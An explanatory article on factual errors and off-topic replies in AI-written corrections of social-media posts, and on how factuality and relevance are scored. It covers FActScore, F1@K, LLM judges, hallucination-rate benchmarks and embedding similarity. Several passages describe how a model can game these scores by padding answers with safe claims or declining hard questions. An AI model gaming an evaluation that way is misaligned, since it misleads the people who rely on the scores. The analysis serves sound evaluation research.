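# Factual errors and irrelevance in AI-written corrections and explanations

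## What makes a correction wrong, and what makes it off-topic?

A correction is a text in which a person or program points out what is wrong or misleading in a claim and explains why. Journalists and fact-checking organisations write them professionally. Volunteers write short ones on X (formerly Twitter) through Community Notes, a system in which contributors write and rate notes on other people's posts. The system shows a note publicly once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write corrections too, within minutes of a post going up. Their prose is almost always clean, but their corrections may contain factual errors, cite pages that don't exist, or address something other than the claim at issue.

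### How a model comes to write one

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust it until it predicts each next token well. In post-training, they use feedback and rewards to adjust its behaviour further, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking with language models, says that models produce text that is coherent and suits its context rather than text that is accurate. It adds that a model learns from mistakes and fiction along with everything else, and has no explicit mechanism for telling them from fact. This describes pretraining fairly but slightly understates the effect of post-training. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) credit post-training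 with significantly reducing false statements in models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends, and the model has learned nothing about what happened after it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023 that, when asked what team Lionel Messi plays for, may answer Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches documents, typically from the web, and adds them to the text the model works from. Most chatbots can do this, but they don't do it for every question. An automatic router decides each time whether a search is worth the cost and the wait.

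The router can fail to search the web when it should. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT answered that no invasion or capture had taken place. *Wired* blamed the model's training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a research institute at Columbia University that publishes in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got the right answer, because this time the program searched the web. The model was probably not retrained in those two days, so CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. Both explanations are needed, because the router did not trigger a search and the old training data then supplied the false answer.

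### Fluency, factuality, faithfulness and relevance

A marking scheme is a good source of working definitions. In *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*, Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had fact-checkers grade corrections to posts on X without knowing the source of each one. The corrections came from Community Notes volunteers, plain GPT-4, and MUSE, a system the researchers built by adding web retrieval and image analysis to a language model.

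The graders' instructions define fluency by misspellings, broken sentences and similar faults, and by how much these confuse the reader. A reply earns the top grade for factuality only if nothing in it is false, unverifiable, cherry-picked or missing necessary context. Graders judge this by what the public could know at the time of writing ("Elon Musk does not own Twitter" was true in 2021 and false in 2023). They score relevance from 0 to 10, based on whether the reply addresses the key point of the post rather than a subsidiary one. The graders also opened every link to check whether it led to a page and whether that page was relevant to the text of the reply. The instructions tell them to compare the page with the reply, not with the post, so a link passes even if the sentence it supports is beside the point.

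Xu, Zhang and Deng, in their 2025 conference paper *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques*, call a correction faithful to a body of evidence if every statement in it is verifiable and supported by that evidence. They add a second condition, refutation, which a faithful correction meets only if it shows that each false statement in the original claim is false. A faithful correction can itself be false if the evidence is wrong. A correction can also be true but unfaithful, as when a model adds a true fact from its training data that the evidence does not contain.

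A correction can fail on any one of these properties while others hold. In February 2023 someone posted that over 100,000 gallons of burning vinyl chloride were destroying the air, water and soil of "Palestine, Ohio". GPT-4, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021, replied that there was no record of any such disaster. The reply was in faultless English and addressed the post's main point, but the fire was real. A different reply, which Zhou and colleagues showed their graders in an example task, fails on relevance. The account of the White House chief of staff had posted that selling oil from the national reserve at $96 a barrel had helped to lower petrol prices, and that refilling it more cheaply now made taxpayers a profit. The reply, which linked to a Bloomberg article, was that Democrats had earlier blocked Republicans from filling the reserve when oil cost $24. It is readable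 and has a source, but it doesn't address the petrol price or the profit. A volunteer who typed "fire is REAL but its EAST palestine" would have written an accurate and relevant correction in poor English.

Researchers usually use "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement presented as fact, such as an invented reference. Critics object that the word treats software as a mind with faulty senses, and have proposed "confabulation", "mirage" and even "bullshit" instead. "Hallucination" is still in use, but it has no single agreed meaning. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping classifications and no unified framework.

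These classifications tend to group off-topic output with other errors. Yang and colleagues divide hallucinations into those that conflict with the world and those that conflict with the model's instructions, its context or its own earlier text. The second group includes cases where a model is asked to summarise one article and summarises a different text. *HAD* (2025), which distinguishes eleven kinds of hallucination, likewise classes output that performs the wrong task or has the wrong subject, length or tone as a faithfulness error. This suits summaries, where the instruction fixes the subject, but it suits corrections less well. A model told to "correct this post" has to work out which sentence in the post matters, and its reply can obey the instruction and stick to its evidence but address the wrong sentence. This is why relevance should be treated as a separate property.

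### Ways of being wrong

An atomic claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check as true or false on its own. One MUSE reply put Florida's highest single-day COVID death toll at 276, on 11 August 2021, and attributed the figure to the state's health department. That sentence contains at least three atomic claims, any of which could be false on its own: that 276 people died that day, that no other day had a higher toll, and that the figure came from the department.

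A wrong verdict is an error about the post as a whole. GPT-4's reply about the Ohio fire correctly said that vinyl chloride is hazardous but got the verdict backwards. Someone who only counted true atomic claims like that one would find the reply partly right.

Some references do not exist. A model can generate a web address as it generates any other text, and the address can look right but lead to an error page. Zhou and colleagues still found dead links when they ran GPT-5.5, a much newer model, without MUSE's retrieval. Dead links are not conclusive evidence of invention, though, since real pages also move or get taken down. Other references are real but do not support the sentence they accompany. These take readers more work to detect, because they have to open the page and read it.

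Outdated information becomes an error when a reply presents it as current. When *Wired* asked Perplexity, another chatbot with web search, its answer was also that Maduro had not been captured, and that he remained president "as of late 2025". CJR allows that the date makes this technically accurate, but that is generous. The same answer flatly ruled out an invasion and suggested that any "sensational claims" probably came from misinformation, which would have led a reader who had heard the news correctly to doubt it.

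A correction can also be true but misleading because it lacks a caveat. One post cited an Israeli study of 196,992 unvaccinated adults as proof that COVID does not cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Two versions of MUSE responded by citing the same report from the CDC, the American public-health agency, which found that patients with COVID had nearly 16 times the risk of myocarditis. The version built on GPT-4 added that the absolute difference was small because myocarditis is rare with or without COVID. The version built on Meta's Llama 3 omitted this caveat, so a reader could easily conclude from its correct figure that myocarditis is a common result of infection.

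### Ways of being beside the point

A teacher of public law posted that the United Kingdom has no codified constitution, "because otherwise" a referendum like the one on EU membership would not have taken place. MUSE's reply rated this partially correct and objected that the country, as an EU member, had effectively been under the EU's codified constitution. The teacher had made no claim about an EU constitution. The reply did not address the doubtful part of the post, which is the implication that a codified constitution would have prevented the referendum. Ireland and France have codified constitutions and hold referendums.

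A reply can also correct a minor error and miss the main point. Llama 3, whose training data ran to December 2023, corrected the town's name in the Ohio post to East Palestine and said the rest appeared accurate. Zhou and colleagues rightly consider this more accurate than GPT-4's denial. But a fact-checker would want to test the post's claim that the fire was one of the biggest ecological disasters in American history.

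When a reply goes off-topic, the sources it cites can too. In the exchange about the oil reserve, the Bloomberg article is relevant to the sentence about $24 oil, so the link would pass if checked only against the reply, but the article doesn't help settle whether taxpayers made a profit.

Padding does less harm. In one case, MUSE replied that there was no public record of Senator Mitch McConnell promising to resign, which was all the post required. It then advised verifying such claims before sharing them and added that "Misinformation can lead to uninformed decisions." Zhou and colleagues count such reminders as useful nudges towards accuracy. They may be right, but the reminders contain no information about McConnell.

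Finally, a program built to correct errors may also correct accurate posts. One accurate post named 2021 and 2022 as the record years for applications to start small businesses in the United States. MUSE replied that the post was accurate but added that only about a third of the applications were for businesses likely to hire anyone. Whether that is helpful context or a quibble depends on what readers took from the post. Real over-correction is hard to study with these posts because the fact-checkers judged only 3% of them to be fully accurate and not misleading.

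### One reply, checked against the list

Xu and colleagues give an example small enough to check completely. Michelle Ananda-Rajah, an Australian Labor politician, claimed that 122,000 people were sleeping rough "tonight", that 80% of them were women, and that one in seven were children aged 12 or under. A language model received the claim along with official figures, wrote a reply, and revised it after criticism.

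| Ananda-Rajah's claim | Evidence given to the model | First reply | Revised reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122,000 people sleep rough | 7,636 sleep rough; 122,494 are homeless | Corrects it | Corrects it |
| 80% of them are women | Men are 66% of rough sleepers and 57% of all homeless people | Does not mention the 80%; gives 66% men for all homeless people | Calls the 80% inaccurate; gives 57% men for all homeless people |
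| One in seven are 12 or under | 208 children under 12 sleep rough, 3% of the total | Nothing | Nothing |

The verdict is right in both versions, but the first contains one false atomic claim, the 66%. The criticism came from the paper's system, MisMitiFact, which uses three small models to check a reply for wrong numbers, wrong entities (names of people, places and organisations) and wrong topic, respectively. The number checker flagged 66 and proposed 57, while the other two found no problems. The evidence does contain the figure 66, but for another group, so a check that only looked for the number there would have missed the error.

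The revision made the reply more factual but less relevant on this point, and none of the three checkers measures that loss of relevance. Ananda-Rajah was talking about rough sleepers, so the figure to compare with her 80% is the 66% of rough sleepers who are men. The first reply gave that number but wrongly applied it to all homeless people. The revision corrected the number instead of the group, so the reply now responds to a statement about rough sleepers with the sex ratio of all homeless people, who are sixteen times as numerous.

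Neither version mentions the children, so by the paper's definition neither refutes the claim. The topic checker was trained on explanations that another model had rewritten to drift off the claim, which did not teach it to catch omissions. This omission matters because the figure for children helps explain the politician's mistake. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, one in seven homeless people were under 12. Her figures of 122,000 and one in seven were therefore both about right for homeless people as a whole, but she applied them to people sleeping rough, for whom they were wrong. Only her 80% figure is wrong for both groups.

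Even the 57% is correct only in relation to the evidence. *Homelessness and homelessness services*, a page from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, gives 56% for the same census. The one-point difference doesn't affect the argument, but it shows that a number can be faithful to the evidence provided without being factually correct.

The claim was about "tonight", but both replies give a figure for "census night" and also fail to mention that the census was in 2021. That was at the height of the COVID pandemic, when, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics notes, state governments were working to get rough sleepers into temporary accommodation. The figure of 7,636 may well be too low for an ordinary night.

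The only padding is two hashtags, and neither version rebuts a claim that Ananda-Rajah did not make. There is no link to check, only a mention of "official figures". If the model had looked for a link, AAP FactCheck's *Labor MP mistaken on homelessness figures* would have seemed ideal because it fact-checks the same politician on the same subject. But it examines the claim that older women are the fastest-growing homeless group, which a reader could not guess from the headline.

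## How is the factual accuracy of a text scored?

Checking the two replies to Ananda-Rajah by hand required census figures and pages from two government bodies. Researchers who compare models have thousands of replies to check and want a numerical score. Some break long texts into atomic claims and count how many are correct. Others ask short questions with one right answer each, and count the right, wrong and missing answers.

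### Counting claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out the claim-by-claim method in *FActScore*, which they tested on biographies written by language models. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, and reword each so that it stands alone ("he" becomes the person's name).
2. Find evidence for each claim. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia.
3. Label each claim as supported by that evidence or not.
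4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. The result is the text's precision.

The sentence about Florida's record COVID death toll shows why the second step takes work. One page might be enough to confirm that 276 people died on 11 August 2021, but confirming that this was a record requires the full series of daily counts.

In symbols, the precision of a text *y* is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

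where $A_y$ is the set of atomic claims in the text, $C$ is the body of evidence, and the bracketed term is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it responds to. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, scored 58%.

Precision alone is easy to game. A model loses nothing by declining the hard biographies, and it can get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence about each of the others. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, therefore added a reward for saying enough. Their test, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, each calling for a long answer. If $S$ is the number of supported claims in an answer and $N$ the number of unsupported ones (claims that don't bear on the question drop out of both), then

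$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R_K=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is again precision. $K$ is the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want, and the recall, $R_K$, is the fraction of that number the answer contains. F1@K is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R_K$, so it is low if either is low. An answer with no supported claims scores 0.

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and the evidence supports 18 of them. Its precision is 18/20, or 0.9. With K set at 40, its recall is 18/40, or 0.45. Its F1@40 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.45 / 1.35, or 0.6.

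The score depends heavily on K. The same answer drops to 0.43 at K = 64 and rises to 0.95 at K = 18. Wei and colleagues used 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of claims in the answers they collected. Values like 64 are far too high for corrections. Even at K = 40, a note of three true, relevant claims scores 0.14, while a 40-claim essay with four errors scores 0.9. Anyone who wants to score Community Notes this way should set K at three or four, or just report precision.

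The name "recall" also overstates what $R_K$ measures, because the score depends only on the number of true claims, not on whether the reader needed them. Neither reply to Ananda-Rajah mentioned the children, and adding another true claim about homelessness would have raised the score as much as adding the missing figure.

### Why long texts fail more often

Precision is an average over claims, so a model with high precision can still make errors in most of its long texts. Suppose that 98% of a model's claims are true and that errors occur independently of each other. The probability that a text of *n* claims has no errors is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 94% for a note of three claims, 55% for a text of 30 and 13% for a report of 100. For 90% of 30-claim texts to have no errors, 99.65% of the model's claims would have to be true.

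Real errors tend to come in clusters. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, employer and dates wrong together. At a given precision, clustering leaves more texts free of errors. At 98% precision, 30-claim texts contain an average of 0.6 errors each. That would make 60% of texts faulty if each faulty text had exactly one error, but only 2% if every claim in the faulty texts were false. The share of wholly true texts could therefore be anywhere between 40% and 98%.

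Zhou and colleagues' top factuality grade for corrections measures the text as a whole, since a single false statement rules it out. It will look harsh beside a precision score for the same text, and the two shouldn't be compared.

### Where to cut, and what counts as evidence

The sentence "Marie Curie, a Warsaw-born physicist and chemist, won a Nobel Prize in 1902" gets the year wrong; it should be 1903. Splitting the sentence into five claims (born in Warsaw, physicist, chemist, won a Nobel Prize, won it in 1902) gives a precision of 0.8, because four of the five are true. Splitting it into two claims, one about who Curie was and one about the prize, gives 0.5. Treating it as a single claim gives 0. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same splitting procedure. Even then, a model can raise its score by padding its answer with safe statements. Ten more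 true statements would raise the score of an answer with 18 true claims out of 20 from 0.90 to 0.93.

Every claim also has the same weight, even the verdict. If GPT-4's false denial of the Ohio fire came with four true statements about vinyl chloride, the reply would score 0.8. Splitting a text into claims can also hide an error in how they are connected, such as a wrong "because" between two true statements. A claim-by-claim check would miss omissions too, so it would pass Llama 3's reply about myocarditis, whose fault was a missing caveat.

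A factual accuracy score also depends on the evidence used to check the text. "Not supported" means only that the checker found no support, and a true claim about an obscure person may be missing from Wikipedia. Suppose the evidence supports 16 of 20 claims, contradicts one and doesn't address the other three. Precision is 0.80 if those three count as failures and 0.94 if the checker leaves them out. Both conventions are defensible, but a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which was used. The gap between the two scores is likely to be widest for corrections of breaking news, where the best evidence may be an hour old and the most widely copied evidence out of date. Sources also disagree, as the two agencies did on the share of homeless Australians who are men, so a strict checker would pass or fail the same sentence depending on which page it used.

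### How good are the judges?

Few projects can afford to have people check every claim, so most use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. SAFE, a judge built by Wei and colleagues, splits an answer into claims, runs Google searches for each one and labels it. Its labels matched existing human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

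That is a good result against paid annotators, and SAFE cost about a twentieth as much. But SAFE was still wrong in roughly 24% of the 28% of cases where the two disagreed, which is nearly 7% of all claims even if the two were never wrong together.

SAFE ran on GPT-3.5, and current models surely make better judges. But they also write more accurate texts, and the score's reliability depends on how many errors the judge makes relative to the writer. Suppose 980 of 1,000 claims are true, and the judge mislabels 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. It will flag 49 true claims and 19 false ones as errors. The measured precision is then 93% instead of 98%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged claims are true. As the writer improves, that share grows unless the judge improves as fast.

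An automatic judge's mistakes affect average scores less than individual labels. Min and colleagues' automatic version of FActScore came within two percentage points of the score from human labels, partly because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. That is accurate enough to rank models whose scores are some way apart, but an editor can't use the average to decide which sentence to delete. Cancellation also doesn't help if the judge makes the same factual errors as the model it is grading, because it will accept that model's errors and mark down a rival that got the facts right.

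### Likeness to a reference answer

Another option is to give people a reference answer and ask how close the model came to it. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions against answers that experts had validated. The researchers converted each rating, from 1 to 5, into a "deviation" of (5 − rating)/4, so a 5 becomes 0% and a 1 becomes 100%. Claude deviated by 47%, Gemini by 49%, and the other eight, including ChatGPT, by 78–81%.

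Aledhari and colleagues say that their measure does not assess absolute correctness, because an open question can have several good answers and the reference is only one of them. It would therefore be a mistake to report their result as "ChatGPT is wrong 80% of the time". The mathematics results also strongly suggest that something other than truth drove the ratings. The same eight chatbots deviated by 76–80% in mathematics, which is very hard to reconcile with how well current models do when someone simply checks the final answer.

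Automatic similarity scores do no better. They explained less than 2% of the variation in the human ratings, and the correlation was weakly negative, with answers that had higher similarity scores getting slightly worse ratings from people.

### Short questions and the option not to answer

When a question has only one short answer, a response's similarity to that answer is nearly the same as its correctness. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote a test of such questions, *AA-Omniscience*, for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. A program drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that no answer is better than a wrong one.

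An LLM judge then puts each answer into one of four classes. For example, one question is how much heat a short ton of coal coke gives off, in millions of British thermal units to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives. The judge only has to compare two short strings, so it has far fewer chances to make a mistake than with a 30-claim essay.

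Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained answers. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a},\qquad \text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it failed to get right, when it could have said that it didn't know. Three invented models, each with 1,000 questions and no partially correct answers, show what follows from that:

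| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of answers given | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% | 6% | 84 |
| Model B | 600 | 240 | 160 | 60% | 24% | 29% | 36 |
| Model C | 200 | 480 | 320 | 60% | 48% | 71% | −28 |

All three have a hallucination rate of 60%, but in none of them are 60% of the answers wrong. The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to an impossible 142%. The rate is actually incorrect answers divided by all questions the model didn't answer correctly, so the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%,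 or about 40% of all questions.

The confusion is understandable, because other tests use the simpler definition. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about the entities in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), counts hallucinations as a share of all responses. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a sound description 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30% of responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and Gemma hardly ever did. By Artificial Analysis's definition, their hallucination rates would be 49% and 96%.

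Tests that count only correct answers reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The index is meant to fix that by subtracting as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. However, it can rank a program well for answering nothing. A program that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Abstaining too much is a real drawback because it leaves questions unanswered. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

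### The figures for autumn 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test. The new version drops the questions that had become too easy or were public, adds new ones, and corrects some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions for the test, which each model answers once.

The table's figures for Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 Astra come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The last column and the entries that begin with "about" or "at least" are calculated from the published figures. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was at least as high as that of Opus 5.5, because only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher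 than GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong, as share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | at least 65% | 59% | at least 44 | at most 21% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is more accurate than either Gemini model and guesses far more often when it doesn't have the answer. Earlier OpenAI models also combined high accuracy with frequent guessing. GPT-5.5 did so in the spring of 2026, as did GPT-5 in 2025, when its accuracy of 39% was the joint highest and its hallucination rate was 81%. The Astra line's hallucination rate rose from 50% in GPT-6 to 59% in GPT-6.2, but this doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. As models become more accurate, the questions they still fail become fewer and harder, so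 a model can guess on a larger share of them and still be wrong less often overall.

Whether Opus 5.5 or Carbon is the better source depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Per 100 questions, Opus gets about seven more right and about 12 more wrong than Carbon. The index gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight, so it favours Carbon. Opus would come out ahead only if a wrong answer did no more than a little over half as much harm as a right one did good. That might be true for someone brainstorming, but it is hard to believe of a public correction, where a wrong answer tells readers that a true post is false. Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models replaces the index with separate components for accuracy and the non-hallucination rate, and counts accuracy double. On that formula, Argon moves ahead of Opus 5.5, though its index is two points lower.

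These numbers are not comparable with earlier ones. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in September, Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old questions, and a month later it had a rate of 4% on the new ones. Some of that drop probably comes from the repaired questions, because when a model answers only if it is sure, the answers marked wrong will often be ones where the answer key itself is wrong. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, which guesses freely, barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

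A poor source can also have a low hallucination rate. On the first version of the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, among the lowest, but an accuracy of only 16%. It was therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions, more than it got right. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was about twice as high, but it was wrong on about 19% of all questions.

### What a single rate hides

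For *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built small artificial worlds in which the truth is known exactly, so they can trace a false statement to a type of mistake. The worlds are based on rooms on a grid with objects, doors, fires and floods, on chess positions, and on logs of a program working at a Linux command line. The researchers give a model a description or log, then ask about what is directly visible, what it was shown earlier, what caused something or will happen next, and what can't be determined from the information provided. Other questions combine several of these. The researchers score answers to the Linux tasks with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge.

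GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 5.0% of the grid questions overall, but the rate was 0.4% for questions about directly visible things and 25.3% for questions about cause and effect. Its overall rate on the Linux logs was similar, at 5.9%, but there it did worst on questions where the right answer was that the log didn't settle the matter. It got 23.1% of those wrong, compared with less than 3% of every other type, and they accounted for nearly four-fifths of its errors on the logs. In the grid rooms it got only 0.1% of such questions wrong, so a good score for admitting ignorance in a tidy setting is weak evidence of how a model will do in a messy one. Fact-checking is messy, and a verdict that the evidence doesn't support is one of the worst errors a correction can contain.

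Rankings also change from task to task. When both had time to reason, Claude Opus 4.6 was within a point of GPT-5.5 on the grid but far behind it at chess, with 24.7% false answers against 0.3%. Without that time, GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of the chess questions wrong. But reasoning made Opus 4.6 slightly worse at cause and effect on the grid (25.2% false answers, up from 20.1%). In one grid level, Opus 4.6 made more errors when the room had an accurate notice board explaining the rules than when it had none (42.0% against 28.4%). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that even accurate text can disrupt a model's reasoning, which would matter for models that write from retrieved web pages.

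These tests measure faithfulness to a described world more than knowledge of the real one. The Linux questions are also weaker because GPT-5.4 both wrote them and judged whether each was answerable, so some of the 23.1% may reflect differences between its interpretation of a log and the tested model's.

An average over questions also does not show whether a model gives the same answer twice. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November, gave 18 models 544 easy prompts several times each. The prompts come in families of four close variants and cover tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple formatting rule. On a single try, the top five models got 96–98% of prompts right, and given four tries they could solve every family. But when a family counted only if the model was right on every variant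 every time, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the leader as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Rojas concludes that the best model still gets about one in 13 easy questions wrong, but this overstates the error rate. The failures are counted by family of questions, and a family fails if any one of its 16 answers (four variants, four tries each) is wrong. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of families. The top five models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must be concentrated in particular families. This is some evidence that the 55% figure for 30-claim texts is too pessimistic, though repeated tries at one puzzle are bound to fail together more often than 30 different claims in an essay.

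The exam also doesn't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image. The part of the exam that applies to corrections is its method of asking more than once. Artificial Analysis asks a model each AA-Omniscience question only once, because ten repeats with a sample of models hardly changed the index. But a model's average can stay about the same while its answers to individual questions change, and someone who asks a chatbot whether a post is true gets only one answer.

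## How is relevance scored, and what takes a model off the point?

Relevance needs its own score because a text can have perfect factual precision without addressing the point at issue. The reply that Democrats had blocked the filling of the oil reserve at $24 is an example, if its one claim is true. F1@K is a partial exception, because a wholly irrelevant answer scores 0. But it ignores irrelevant claims instead of counting them against the answer, so a model can surround three good sentences with thirty irrelevant ones without lowering its score.

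### Asking people or a model

The fact-checkers who graded corrections for Zhou and colleagues could give a 10 for relevance to any reply that addressed "(at least) the most critical point" of the post. A reply that does this in its first sentence and then goes off topic for a paragraph can still get a 10, so the scores can show that a reply missed the main point but not that it was padded.

The graders agreed more on relevance than on factuality, even though relevance sounds more subjective. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.51 for relevance and from 0.28 to 0.40 for factuality. The gap is suggestive at best, because the two questions used different scales and each pair of graders had only seven posts in common.

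Their question about links is weaker because a page passes if it "is relevant to or supports" the reply. A page can therefore pass by covering the right subject without backing the claim. For example, a general page on myocarditis would pass as a source for the statement that COVID multiplies the risk of myocarditis by nearly 16.

A language model can also do the grading. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a conversation and two candidate replies to the latest message. It picked the better reply or called a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. Its choices matched those of human annotators at least 90% of the time. However, a judge that only compares replies will call a tie when both miss the point. It is also easier to stay on topic in a conversation than to address the key point of a post. The reply about $24 oil could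 well pass as on topic because it is about the oil reserve.

### Calculating similarity

A cheaper method needs no judge. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If *u* and *v* are the embeddings of two texts, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

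The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means that the texts are more alike.

The main weakness of embeddings is that they can score a statement as similar to its denial. In a crude embedding that just counts words, "COVID causes myocarditis" and "COVID never causes myocarditis" share three words, which gives a similarity of 3/(√3 × √4), or 0.87. "Infection can inflame the heart" shares no words with the first sentence, so their similarity is 0 although they mean nearly the same thing. Modern embeddings recognise synonyms much better, but they still tend to place a statement close to its denial because both are about the same subject. Shared vocabulary is therefore not evidence that a page supports a claim, since a page that refutes the claim may score just as high.

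Zhou and colleagues checked the links that GPT-5.5 produced without MUSE's retrieval by measuring the cosine similarity between each linked page and the text of the reply. They set the cut-off at 0.1, which best matched their experts' labels (an F1 score of 0.86). They describe the links that passed as relevant and as supporting the associated claims. It is fair to call the links relevant, but so low a similarity can't establish that they support the claims. The good match with the experts' labels can't establish this either, because those labels also didn't separate relevance from support.

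Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, studied the text that models write before giving a final answer. They tried to measure something closer to usefulness by instructing the embedding model to look for reasoning relevant to answering the question. They acknowledge that text that only paraphrases the question can still score high. This hardly affected their averages, but it would matter more for corrections, which often begin by restating the claim.

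Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the ratings of five people, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in the same order. This overstates how well the measure works, because 198 of the 600 outputs had no text before the answer, and by rule these got the lowest score from both the measure and the raters. If the raters scored all the other 402 above the minimum, the correlation would have been about 0.69 or more even if the measure had ordered them at random.

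### Working back from the answer to the question

*Ragas* (2023), a set of automatic measures for systems that write from retrieved documents, takes a less direct route. A language model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it could be answering. The program then compares each of them with the question the user actually asked:

$$\text{answer relevance}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(E(q),E(q_i)\big)$$

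Here *q* is the user's question, *q*ᵢ is one of the generated questions and *E* turns a text into its embedding. A model might generate "Who stopped the reserve from being filled when oil was cheap?" from the reply about the oil reserve. That question is only partly similar to "Did selling the oil lower petrol prices and make a profit?", so the reply should get a middling score at best.

GPT-4's false denial of the Ohio fire would score well on relevance because it answers whether there was a fire. This is correct behaviour for a relevance measure, but it means the score alone doesn't show whether an answer is good. A low score is harder to interpret. The answer may be off-topic, vague or incomplete, according to *ragR* (2026), a version of these measures for the R programming language.

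Corrections raise a further difficulty because someone has to turn the post into a question. The law teacher's post could become "Does the United Kingdom have a codified constitution?" or "Would a codified constitution have prevented the referendum?" MUSE's reply would score well on the first and badly on the second. Whoever chooses between them has to decide what the post's key point is, and the automatic score was supposed to replace that judgement.

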